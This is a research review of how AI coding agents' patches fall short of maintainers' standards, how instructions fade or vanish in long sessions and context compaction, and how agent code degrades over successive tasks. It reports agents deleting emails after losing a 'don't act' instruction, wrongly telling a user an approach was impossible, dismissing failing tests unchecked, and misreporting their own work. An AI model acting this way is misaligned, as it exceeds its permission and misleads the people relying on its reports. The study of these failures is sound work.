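By this estimate, reviewers would still reject somewhat under half of the passing patches after allowing for their inconsistency. METR puts the share at roughly half.

The adjustment assumes that inconsistency reduces acceptances by the same proportion for AI patches as for human ones. It is also based on 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, because those patches are now part of the projects' code. If that made them more lenient, the true gap is smaller.

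The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but fell short on quality, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. So the tests had missed functional errors as well as broken conventions. Claude Opus 4 had far fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and far more whose only problem was quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

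The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so differences between the projects can't be separated from differences between the reviewers. METR also found that acceptance rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than pass rates, but this difference mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

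### Which rules would block a merge

Neither SWE-CC nor SWE-SHIELD takes account of how much a rule matters. SWE-CC gives a missing full stop the same weight as a skipped test run, while in SWE-SHIELD one violated constraint outweighs any number satisfied. Dang and colleagues open with a Django patch whose new test breaks a rule about checking for true and false values:

```python
self.assertTrue(all(...))        # the agent's version
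self.assertIs(all(...), True)    # the form Django requires
```

The rule is useful because `assertTrue` also accepts values such as 1 or a non-empty list. But Python's `all()` only returns `True` or `False`, so the two lines are equivalent in this patch. A maintainer would probably fix the violation in passing or mention it in a comment.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which maintainers drew this distinction themselves. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after, and grading criteria for each task. They marked a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse a patch that failed it, and gave the other criteria weights. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and a model's score is an average over five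 runs.

A blocker need not affect what the program does. In one task, agents had to replace every warning in a C++ project with calls to a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly handled long warnings in the second of these ways:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"      // required
              << "second line\n";

LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";     // Claude Opus 4.8
std::cerr << "second line\n";
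```

Today both print the same text in the same place. If somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will split each warning in two.

FrontierCode is the nearest thing to a follow-up of METR's review with newer models. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on a harder version released in October, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. A patch that clears every blocker still loses points for lesser flaws, so the scores aren't acceptance rates, and the share of patches without a blocking fault is at least as high as the score and probably higher. The scores also can't be compared directly with METR's gap, because the tasks are deliberately hard, a language model grades some of the criteria, and there is no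 set of human patches to serve as a baseline.

Most of these projects lack a human baseline. Yu and colleagues found that some human patches in existing benchmarks also break the relevant design constraints, but they don't give a number. SWE-CC has no compliance rate for human contributors either. METR's 68% is the only human baseline, and it suggests that an unadjusted violation rate makes agents look worse, relative to people, than they are.

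### One attempt or several

Human contributors can usually revise a patch after review, but the agents in METR's study could not. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It expects that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems.

Yu and colleagues gave each agent its own patch and the constraints for that issue, then asked for an improved version. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that violated a constraint fell from 37% to 31%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 40% to 35%. After revision, every model except GPT-5 passed fewer tests. In one case, the constraint was to reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions wherever they were available. The revised patch called them, but not as the first option, and it still ran its own copy of the logic in some situations.

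The corrections Yang and colleagues sent worked much better for skipped checks, perhaps because each message named a single violation that the agent could fix by running a command. Real review comments are rarely that specific, and a maintainer has to read the patch closely enough to find the problem before anyone can ask the agent to fix it.

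## Experiments on instructions lost in long sessions

A maintainer's correction, like any other instruction, helps only while the agent still has it and acts on it. In a long session, an instruction can stay in the context window but lose its influence on what the model writes, or it can be lost in compaction, when a summary replaces earlier parts of the session. These problems need different fixes, because a better summary won't help if the model ignores a rule that is still in its prompt, and even a more careful model can't follow a rule that has been removed.

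### Rules that fade while still in the prompt

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 12 models through a scripted session about a failed cache connection. At the second turn, the agent reads a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three require something in every response, such as the incident number INC-08453, and the other five prohibit something, such as bullet points or the word "however". At a turn between the 5th and the 25th, the user asks for a written report on the incident, and a program checks the report against the rules.

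Gamage recorded results for each rule in four of the models. This table shows how often their reports followed some of the rules, with 30 trials for nearly every figure:

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3, include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
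| Qwen 3.5 397B, no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, end with an audit tag | 47% | 23% | 40% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 60% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma had only two violations in 363 trials, and Gamage couldn't establish why it had so few. For the other eight models, the data show only whether a report broke any rule. Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate rose from 16% at turn 5 to 27% at turn 25, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 3% to 20%, while GPT-4.1's had no clear trend. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule every time, even at turn 5.

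The paper's title is broader than this evidence. Most of the decay comes from the ban on bullet points. Compliance with the bans on "however" and the first person stayed at 90% or higher in all four models. Qwen often left out the required audit tag from the start. Many models habitually use bullet points, and a request for a detailed report encourages them, so the result may reflect that habit more than how models handle prohibitions in general. Gamage expects bans on disclosing passwords or running untrusted code to decay in the same way, but didn't test any.

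The cause is also uncertain. Gamage argues that the policy file gets less of the model's attention as other text accumulates, but the experiment couldn't measure attention directly. Gamage acknowledges that the model may instead be copying its own earlier responses. It would then keep including the incident number because its earlier responses did, and keep using bullet points once it had broken the ban on them.

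Adding text to the prompt can make a model less likely to follow a rule, even early in a session. When Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, the share of turn-5 reports without bullet points fell from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, because equally long or longer descriptions of monitoring tools lowered compliance much less, or not at all, in two other models.

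A model can also struggle because it must meet many requirements at once. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents write the server side of web applications. The required behaviour stayed the same, but some versions of a task also prescribed structure, such as an architectural pattern, a database and a library for accessing it. When the task prescribed all of this, the more capable agents passed a share of the test checks that was on average 30 percentage points lower than in the baseline version. They did better with Flask, a minimal framework, than with Django or FastAPI, which have more conventions. Faulty database code was a leading cause of failure.

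These requirements accumulated within a single task, so the experiment doesn't measure forgetting over time. But developers often add requirements as they go, which could make a long session harder even if every instruction stayed in the prompt.

### How compaction works, step by step

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, illustrate compaction with a small job for Codex. Here it is with one instruction added:

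1. The user asks the agent to fix a type error in `main.py` and adds, "Don't change the tests."
2. The agent reads the file, patches line 42 and runs the tests, which produce a very long output.
3. The history passes a set length, somewhat below the limit of the context window. The harness sends all of it to the model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
4. The harness replaces the history with the model's summary.
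5. The model continues from the summary. If the summary lists the failing tests but leaves out the user's restriction, editing a test may look like a reasonable next step.
6. When the history grows too long again, the model summarises the old summary together with the newer work.

The full transcript usually stays on disk, but the harness no longer sends it to the model. Summarising it again for every request would be too slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Before summarising, some harnesses try reducing only the tool outputs, which leaves the user's messages unchanged. Claude Code can compress long outputs, and OpenCode can remove old ones.

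The model has to write the summary before it knows what the next step will require, and even with a strong hint it may keep the wrong things. In a deliberately harsh test, Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was among them. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses, and a standard data structure of the same size made far fewer errors. A user's instructions are far fewer than 15,000 items and easier to summarise, so this result doesn't predict how many instructions survive compaction.

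### What the summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured whether users' constraints survived compaction in 44 real sessions between developers and Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 listed 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The same model then read only the next summary and judged whether an agent working from it would still know about each constraint.

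| Kind of constraint | Example | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |
| All constraints, including other kinds | | 19% |

These percentages are based on small counts. They imply that the summaries dropped 6 of 96 feature requirements and 14 of 39 process instructions. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same summaries, it put the overall loss at 24.5%, but the pattern was similar, and feature requirements were again dropped least often.

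Salle and colleagues explain the pattern by what an agent can recover. If a summary omits an existing feature, the agent can find it again by reading the code. But it can't learn from the files that the user wanted a pause between phases or a certain folder left alone. This explains why some losses matter more than others, but not why the summaries drop those constraints more often. A good summary would give them more space, because the files don't record them. The paper's hypothesis about the drop rates is more convincing. It suggests that the model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and so leaves out restrictions that it needs only to continue correctly.

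Models differ greatly in what they drop. In ProgramBench, another of the paper's tests, an agent rebuilds a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The prompt for the summary explicitly asks for constraints that should persist. Even so, many summaries left the rules out:

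| Model | Rules missing from a summary, on average | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 of 3 | 99% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 of 3 | 90% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 of 3 | 43% | 0% |

The table may exaggerate the gap somewhat because it counts every summary in a run. The GPT models compacted more often at the lower limits, so more of their summaries came after several earlier ones. But both GPT models dropped more than one rule on average at the first compaction.

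### Three compactions in a row

Suppose that each compaction removed the same share of constraints as in the real sessions, and that each loss was independent of the others. After three compactions, the summaries would still contain:

```
feature requirements:  (1 − 6/96)³   = 82%
process instructions:  (1 − 14/39)³  = 26%
scope exclusions:      (1 − 0.368)³  = 25%
```

An agent would then still know most of what to build but only a quarter of what to leave alone.

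The losses are probably not independent, though. A constraint that survives the first summary because it is prominent may survive the next for the same reason, or because it is now in a short list that the model can easily copy. Constraints are also probably lost together, since a summary that omits a list of instructions drops everything on it.

In ProgramBench, which offers a rough check, models had lost an average of 0.92 of the three rules (31%) after the first compaction. If each compaction independently removed remaining rules at that rate, 97% would have been gone by the tenth, but the actual loss was 1.93 of three (64%). Averaging over different models explains some of this gap, because GPT-5.3-Codex loses nearly everything early and Claude Opus 4.6 loses little. The 25% figure for scope exclusions is therefore probably too low as an average, although it could be too high for some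 models.

### Why another experiment found much heavier losses

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one constraint to the first message of each long history, usually about 100,000 tokens, and compacted the whole history in a single step. Only 17% of the constraints survived, compared with 81% in the real sessions.

Several features of this design make losses more likely. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were open models, and the smallest was Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Two other methods didn't write summaries and kept almost nothing. One of them retained just the last five turns. Some of the histories were also artificial. Losses were heaviest in the chat dataset, where each history joined about 128 separate conversations, most of which had no special connection to the constraint. With histories of only 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90% in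 a dataset of agents using tools.

Artificial histories can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, using the unaltered coding sessions that followed. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. However, they found the constraints by searching for phrases such as "do not" and "never", so the sample is mostly prohibitions, the kind that summaries drop most often. Their judge also counted a constraint as kept only if the summary stated it as an instruction, while Salle and colleagues' judge accepted a clear implication.

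The choice of model could account for much of the rest. On ProgramBench, with the same prompt and rules, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries kept 83% of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's kept 9%. Neither 17% nor 81% is a general rate at which instructions are kept.

### A summary that reversed a decision

A summary can also replace a correct conclusion with a wrong one. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a session in which a user of Pi, a coding-agent harness, wanted to copy text from its window without stray line breaks. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could intercept Pi's own copy function and decided to write one. The session was first summarized, or compacted, before the agent had written any of the extension. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its original approach was impossible.

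The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and changed only how the harness handled the history:

| Method | Runs that kept the original approach |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Word-for-word record of the user's and agent's messages, without tool outputs | 24 of 35 |
| Automatic digest, mostly of recent work | 12 of 35 |
| Pi's default summary, written by the model | 13 of 35 |

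Of the 35 default summaries, 26 contained an unqualified statement that the approach couldn't work. The agent had resolved that objection before the compaction, but only in its private reasoning, which Pi leaves out of its summary requests. Some agents then treated the statement as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed" the point earlier. The effect was stronger with GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, which kept the approach in none of 20 runs with the default summary and in 14 of 20 with a word-for-word record.

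Woolford and Suzuki selected this single case because compaction had gone wrong in it, so it can't show how common such reversals are. Woolford also designed the method that did best. The model's ability and the difficulty of the task are unlikely to explain the failures, though, because the agent succeeded in every run without compaction, when it kept its full history.

### Why task scores often stay flat

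Losses like these may not show up in a benchmark score. Salle and colleagues set compaction to start at different context lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, whose score for reproducing research papers was about 0.60 at the higher settings and 0.38 at the lowest.

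In these benchmarks, the goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work stays on disk, so an agent that forgets its progress can check the files. The scores also depend little on how the agent did the work. When Salle and colleagues gave a zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell as compactions accumulated, from 0.03 below the task average with no compaction to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. But runs with more compactions are also longer, so the agent has more chances to break a rule. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, the agent did so before the first compaction.

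A more direct test compared how often agents broke a rule after a summary had kept or dropped it. On ProgramBench, agents broke 0.6% of the dropped rules and 0.3% of the kept ones before the next compaction. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. Another 24 dropped rules never came up again, so losing them did no visible harm. Session logs are needed to determine how many real breakdowns come from lost context.

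The effect was much larger in an experiment where only the forgotten instruction kept the agent from taking an obvious next step. Wang and colleagues had an agent suggest emails to delete and told it, "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. The paper's counts imply that the agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary lost the instruction and 8% of those where it was kept. The 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five versions of the user's message, so they aren't fully independent.

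### Restating, listing and saving instructions

In the same email experiment, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 when the first message after compaction repeated the instruction. Restating the rule helped, but the agent sometimes broke it even with the reminder in its prompt.

Gamage also recommends restating rules at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral, but does not report testing this. The intervals are based on when a model's compliance with the ban on bullet points is estimated to fall to 50%, so a user who waited that long would already have seen many violations.

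Careful wording makes an instruction only modestly more likely to survive. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the survival rate rose from 9% to 22% when the user introduced the constraint as important, and to 24% when they also said that it applied for the rest of the session. Asking the summarising model to preserve every user constraint also helped, but the survival rate in the chat dataset stayed below 40%.

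Keeping constraints in a separate list worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting constraint into a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the dataset. Another model then had to choose between an action that followed the constraint and one that broke it. It chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% with the summary alone, when guessing would give 50%. However, choosing between two labelled options is easier than remembering a rule in the middle of a task. The list also only grows, so it could preserve an instruction that the user has since withdrawn.

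Saving the whole history to a file is simpler, but Salle and colleagues found that it didn't raise task scores, even though the summary included the file's location. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers didn't test whether the file helped agents follow rules.

An agent with a saved history must also realise it needs to look something up. The word-for-word method in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment included a search tool that covered the full history, including the agent's reasoning, and a note explaining what compaction had removed. Agents used the tool 37 times, mostly to recover exact tool outputs. Only 8 searches concerned the design or earlier decisions. Six of those returned the original plan, and five of the six runs then followed it. Without the note, agents searched just as often but never asked about the design.

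An agent can search for a plan it half remembers more easily than for a prohibition it has forgotten, because if it no longer knows a folder is off limits, it has no reason to check before editing the folder. Keeping rules in a repository file avoids this problem if the harness reloads the file after each compaction, but an instruction that a developer types halfway through a session isn't in the file unless somebody adds it.

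## Experiments on code that changes over many steps

In SWE-bench and most similar benchmarks, each task starts from code that the project's developers wrote, and nobody builds on the agent's patch after the tests have run. In a real project, each session starts from the code left by the previous one, so a patch has to preserve what earlier changes achieved, and later changes have to build on it. If an agent writes a second paging component, someone who later fixes a paging bug may fix it in only one of the two.

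### Building on an agent's code or a person's

One way to measure this is to give an agent the same task twice, once on top of human code and once on top of an agent's. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, present CodeThread, which makes such pairs out of existing benchmarks:

1. The researchers take a benchmark issue and delete the bodies of the functions it concerns, leaving only their names and arguments.
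2. An agent writes the bodies again. Its version counts only if it passes all the existing tests and doesn't already solve the issue.
3. The agent then works on the issue twice, once from its own version and once from the original human code.

Patel and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on four benchmarks. The pass rate was lower on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, higher in three and equal in one. The largest fall was 13 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of professional codebases. The largest gain was 6 points, which was only one extra success in 16 tasks. On average, pass rates fell by 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

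Failing tests can't explain this gap, because the agent's version had to pass the existing tests first. Standard measures of messy code, such as a function's length or the number of paths through it, didn't explain it either. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, these measures of the agent's first version didn't predict which. A better clue was whether the agent had changed how the code treats bad input or errors. A made-up example:

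```python
timeout = config.timeout                    # human: error if the setting is missing
timeout = getattr(config, "timeout", None)  # agent: carries on with None
```

When there was such a difference, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.8 times as high as without one. But a model used as a judge attributed only about a fifth of the failures it examined to this cause, and most of the rest remain unexplained.

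### Earlier tests that already fail

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different diagnosis. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once on code containing the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and once on code containing its own. They tested five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

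| Later tasks | Number | New task solved and earlier tests pass, developers' code | The same, agent's own code | Change in solving the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Agent's code already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Weighting the last column by the number of tasks shows that about nine tenths of the 5.6-point gap comes from tasks where the starting code already failed an earlier test. When the agent's code passed the earlier tests, it was about as good a base as the developers' code.

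"Already failing" mostly means that the earlier task was never finished, rather than that the agent broke working code. The systems solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks started from an unfinished first one. The agents also never saw the tests and weren't told to repair anything, so the 1.9% is unsurprising. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. The agent split the string in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. For the next task, it found its own code, copied the same method into a second place and failed again.

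Agents also broke working behaviour. When they started from the developers' code, which passed every earlier test, they solved about 46% of the later tasks, but the share they solved without breaking an earlier test was only 34%. So roughly a quarter of their successful changes broke behaviour that an earlier task had established.

Code can also pass the tests for earlier tasks and then fail on later ones. One task was to make a scheduling library run under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developer defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next, but the third task involved code that relied on the shared definition, and 8 of its 10 tests crashed in the agent's version. The example is somewhat artificial because the project's developers wrote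 that later code on top of their own fix. Anyone working from the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For code that passed the earlier tests, Pan and colleagues' margin of error for success on the new task ranges from 4 points worse to 1 point better, so their results don't rule out a penalty as small as the one CodeThread found for bug fixes. The agents in CodeThread also rewrote whole functions, which leaves more room for untested changes in behaviour than the small patches in SWE-Maintain, where the developers' version typically changed 17 lines.

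Pan and colleagues advise practitioners to protect later maintenance by keeping old tests passing, "not reviewing agent code for style or structural drift". Their sequences of three tasks are too short to support this advice. They also measure outcomes by whether another agent passes the next tests, which leaves out the effort a person needs to read the code and the project rules that no test covers.

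### Longer sequences and newer models

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each. Each task uses one workspace and one session throughout, and tests after every round check all the requirements still in force. The first failure ends the attempt, and the remaining rounds score zero. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54% and GPT-5.5 scored 52% when the best of four attempts was counted for each round. They scored 77% and 74% with only one attempt when a reference solution supplied all the earlier rounds.

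Across all 13 agents, the share of rounds passed fell from 47% in round 1 to 21% in round 5 and 8% in round 10. Much of a fall like this comes from the scoring. An agent with a constant 90% chance of passing each round would pass all ten only 35% of the time, even if its code never became harder to extend. The effect of changing requirements is more informative. In early rounds, agents passed 43% of the rounds that extended a program, 32% of those that corrected an earlier requirement and 25% of those that contradicted one. Some of the stronger agents' failures came from old behaviour they should have removed.

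*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on 73 real software features, each developed over 2 to 10 stages. An agent that fails a stage continues without being told that it failed. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 84% of first stages but completed 49% of the features. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of first stages and completed 37% of the features, while ten agents averaged 63% and 28.5%.

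The compounding risk of failure at each stage explains the completion rate for shorter features. If 63% of first stages pass, and 70% of next stages pass after a success, then 44% of two-stage features should succeed, and 44.4% did. The same calculation predicts at most 15% for features with five or more stages, but agents completed only 1.5% of those. Longer features may simply be harder. When all earlier stages had passed, the pass rate didn't decline from one stage to the next.

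After a failed stage, however, agents passed the tests for the next stage's new behaviour only 23% of the time, compared with 70% after a success. Difficult features could explain some of this gap, but it was nearly as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature (29% against 73%). They attribute 73% of failed later stages at least partly to an inherited defect. This fits the SWE-Maintain finding that correct agent-written code was a reasonable base for later work and wrong code was a bad one.

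In 95% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Their own tests didn't help much. Of the stages that ended with a passing self-test, 53% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50% of all stages. When a self-test failed, agents usually said the failure was unrelated to their change or older than it, but they had checked by running the test on the starting code in only 7% of those cases.

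### Duplicated functions and overgrown ones

Duplicate code can accumulate while the tests keep passing. Ma and colleagues, whose agents often left their own earlier functions unused, also counted how often an agent rewrote an existing function instead of calling it. They counted a function as rewritten if the new code did not call it but called at least 80% of the functions that the existing one calls. The share of task sequences containing such a duplicate rose from 13.8% after one turn to 50.8% after five, while the pass rate barely changed.

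This measure can only rise, since a duplicate stays in the count. A constant 13.8% chance of duplication per turn would produce 52% after five turns, so the increase doesn't show that agents duplicate code more often as a project grows. The problem is that nobody removes the copies. Agents did read less of the original library, though, opening 84% of its relevant functions on the first turn and 35% on the fifth.

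In a further test, Qwen3.7-Plus reused 30% of its relevant earlier functions when the task description left out its earlier work, 68% when it listed the earlier functions with a short description of each, and 29% when it included all of the earlier source code. The version with the list also explicitly encouraged reuse, while the version with the source code didn't, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

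*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how complexity was distributed in programs that fifteen models wrote from scratch and then extended over three to eight steps. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity was in functions with more than ten independent paths. One `main()` function by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines because the model kept adding branches to it. On average, functions with more than ten paths held 68% of the complexity, compared with 34% in 473 human-run Python projects. This comparison is rough because the agents' programs were small and new. Comparing how quickly the share grew is even rougher, because each of the agents' steps added a whole feature, whereas the researchers sampled individual commits from the human projects.

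A prompt listing bad habits to avoid reduced that share from 49% to 21% for GPT-5.5. But the code still got worse from step to step, and the share of steps passing every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. It is less clear whether messy code makes the next agent more likely to fail. Neither CodeThread nor SWE-Maintain found that complexity in the earlier change predicted later failure, although SWE-Maintain had only 36 suitable failures to examine.

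### How one choice spreads

An early decision can also affect later code by serving as an example. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four recent Claude and GPT models to add a function to a small web application. Several details could be written in two ways, such as returning a task's identifier as a number or as text. Without examples, all four models preferred the same option. When all the existing code used the other option, the models followed it in 359 of 360 trials.

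The prompt had told them to follow the project's conventions, which partly explains this. It is more surprising that they applied the instruction so narrowly. They adopted a convention in 96% of trials when three examples of it appeared in files about tasks, the part of the application they were extending. They adopted it in 4% when the three examples were in the equivalent files about projects and the task files did the opposite. A mistaken choice could therefore spread easily within one part of a codebase while a good convention in another part had little influence. A written rule that took priority over the existing code reversed the choice in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 for a code sample alone.

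Neglect of documentation may persist similarly. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) tracked code files after a change. A later change updated the documentation within 90 days 48% of the time if the first change had included documentation, and 24% of the time if it hadn't. Projects' different habits explain some of this gap, but a smaller gap remained within the same project.

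Evidence of drift in a project's overall architecture is weaker. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar ones that hadn't, using monthly snapshots over 13 months. According to the summary in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), adoption didn't change the number of "architectural smells", recurring flaws in how the parts of a program depend on each other. Thirteen months may be too short for such flaws to build up, and people in these projects could still reject or rework what the agents wrote.

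### Code that doesn't compile

Misaligned code parses and usually runs, but some AI-written code can't run at all. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had models redo 212 small commits from eight open-source projects in C, a language whose programs must be compiled before they run. Each model received the commit message, the name of the function and the file, and had one attempt with no tools. Depending on the model, 2 to 32 of the 212 results (1% to 15%) didn't compile.

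In one case, the correct element was "the one at index p", according to the message, and the developer's fix changed a single variable. GPT-4o instead rewrote the calculation of `p` using a field, `deque->head`, that doesn't exist. Such code follows C's grammar, but the compiler rejects the unknown name. Of the results the researchers could test, 72% to 87% passed the project's tests.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two models, Ministral 3 and Qwen3-Coder, are small, with 14 and 30 billion parameters. An agent with a compiler would see these errors at once and could correct them. But newer agents have a related problem. In about 9% of all FeatureArc stages, the hidden tests didn't compile against the agent's code, most often because a function was missing or had the wrong arguments. The specification for the current or an earlier stage had given about three quarters of the missing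 names. The agent's own build can still succeed, because the fault appears only when other code tries to use the missing names.

### The missing reviewer

Most of these experiments leave out the people who would normally keep damage from accumulating. FeatureArc does this deliberately to see what happens when a user only sends the next request. In SWE-Maintain, the tests for a finished task stay hidden, whereas a real project would usually add them to its test suite and run them on every change. A maintainer would then see many of the failures before the next task began, so the share of starting points with failing tests, two thirds, is probably far higher than a well-run project would tolerate. Review would catch less of the damage that leaves tests passing, such as a duplicated function or a changed default.

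Checks between steps can be automated. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), agents built a C compiler of 219,676 lines over 1,019 working episodes. Each change had to pass verification and review within the system before later episodes could build on it. A C compiler suits this approach unusually well because a published standard specifies the language more completely than most projects specify their requirements, and any existing C program can serve as a test.

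None of these experiments had people continue from the agents' code. Patel and colleagues considered doing this but would have needed to recruit many developers. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds, so its success rate may be a poor measure of how much such a function slows down a human maintainer.

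## Logs of real sessions between developers and coding agents

Session logs include real developers, whom most of these experiments leave out. A log contains the developer's messages, the agent's replies and often its tool calls, so researchers can compare what the developer asked for with what the agent did, and read any complaints that followed. But researchers don't control the conditions, and developers pick their own tasks and tools, so logs are better evidence of which problems come up than of what causes them.

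### Finding 16,118 breakdowns

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories, from September 2024 to April 2026. In about 12,200 of them, the developer chatted with an assistant inside a code editor such as Cursor. In the rest, the developer used a command-line agent, usually Claude Code, which takes on larger jobs and works more independently.

They looked for breakdowns, which they define as failures that become visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the logs in three passes:

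1. It read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every apparent breakdown, with quotations from the conversation. This produced 29,896 records.
2. It checked whether the quotations supported each record, and kept 16,118 (54%). Many of the discarded records criticised an agent for something the developer hadn't complained about, or claimed that an agent had skipped a step that the log might simply not show.
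3. It labelled each remaining breakdown by form, cause, damage and resolution.

Two people then read 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them to be genuine. The researchers had discarded nearly half of the records, but when they tried a looser version of the second pass and checked 30 of the extra records it let through, 27 were false alarms.

The definition excludes more breakdowns than the filter does, because it doesn't count problems that developers fix by hand without comment or never notice. A duplicated function that works may never draw a complaint, so these logs contain little of the misaligned code that only a careful reviewer would catch. Small mistakes are also more likely to go uncounted than broken rules because, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, developers are less likely to object to small mistakes they can correct themselves.

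### Seven forms of breakdown

The table gives each form's share of the breakdowns. The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of breakdowns had more than one form.

| Form | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
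| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
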